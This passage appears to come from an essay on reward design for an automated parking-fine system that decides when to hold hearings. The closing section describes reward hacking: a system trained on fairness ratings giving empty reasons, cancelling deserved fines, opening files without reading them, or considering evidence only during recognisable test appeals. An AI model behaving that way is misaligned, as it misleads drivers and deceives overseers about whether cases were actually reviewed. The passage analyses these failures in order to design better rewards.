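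If fair process matters because of the information it gives people, a fixed reward for hearings is a mistake. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that an officer is honest. She believes that honest officers hold careful hearings 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a careful hearing raises her estimate to 75%, and a careless one lowers it to 12.5%, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. Now suppose a published audit has already made her 99% sure that he is honest. A careful hearing raises her estimate to 99.7%, and a careless one lowers it to 93.4%, a difference of about 6 points. Because the quality of the hearing now changes her estimate only about a tenth as much, the reward for a careful hearing should be smaller.

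The driver's uncertainty is what matters here. She may have no idea whether a ruling is correct, even when the system rates it as almost certainly correct. Engineers who reduce the weight on hearings as the system's confidence grows would therefore remove them too early. She also cannot learn her standing in the city from the ruling's accuracy, which is one way to reconcile the informational reading with the hiring experiment.

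If people value fair process for its own sake, engineers can add a term for it to the system's objective or impose it as a constraint. Only the constraint guarantees hearings when their cost rises. In the worked example, a process term of 0.8 is enough to keep hearings that cost 1 unit. If the cost rises to 2, the system drops them, because the benefits are only 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. A rule that every driver must have a hearing would keep them at either cost. The term suits someone who sees a hearing as one good among others rather than as a driver's right, which calls for a constraint.

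Some constraints can't be expressed as a single utility function. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. Suppose the city requires hearings for at least half of drivers on average, and each hearing costs 0.5 more than it saves. Always holding hearings ranks above never holding them, because never holding them breaks the rule. If each policy is then mixed equally with always holding hearings, the first is unchanged and still has a net cost of 0.5 per driver. The second now provides hearings half the time, which satisfies the rule at a net cost of only 0.25 per driver, so it ranks higher.

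Engineers who want such a rule can keep process and results as separate rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies with one fixed action for each state, there are several Markov rewards that together pick out that set. This includes the two consistent policies that no single reward could express. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra flexibility requires violating at least one of the axioms.

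The three readings may all be partly true. A system could estimate how the value of a hearing changes with the errors it prevents and with what drivers don't know, and treat the remainder as a process term. But the remainder would also include any influence the engineers failed to measure, such as concern about standing, so it would not prove that people value hearings for their own sake.

### Why not reward the feeling of fairness?

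Rewarding the system for high fairness ratings from drivers would avoid having to decide which features of the process matter. But an agency that discards drivers' submissions can earn the same ratings as one that reads them, as in the earlier example of two cities. Rewarding ratings therefore creates no incentive to read submissions, and favors skipping them if reading takes any time or resources.

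Such a system could also raise its score by giving empty reasons and sympathetic replies, or by cancelling fines that drivers deserve, since people who win tend to think better of the procedure. It could do this without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and the reward is the same whether drivers were treated fairly or only felt that they were.

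Ratings can still show which features people care about. If they show that drivers want someone to consider their evidence, engineers can reward that directly and measure it without ratings. A reward machine depends on such measurements because it needs a signal that an event such as "considered the evidence" has happened. If the signal is only that the system opened the file, the system can open every file and ignore the contents. The paired test appeals suggested earlier would provide a better signal, with the system rewarded when the decisive photograph changes its ruling. The test appeals would have to look like real ones, or the system could learn to consider the evidence only during tests.
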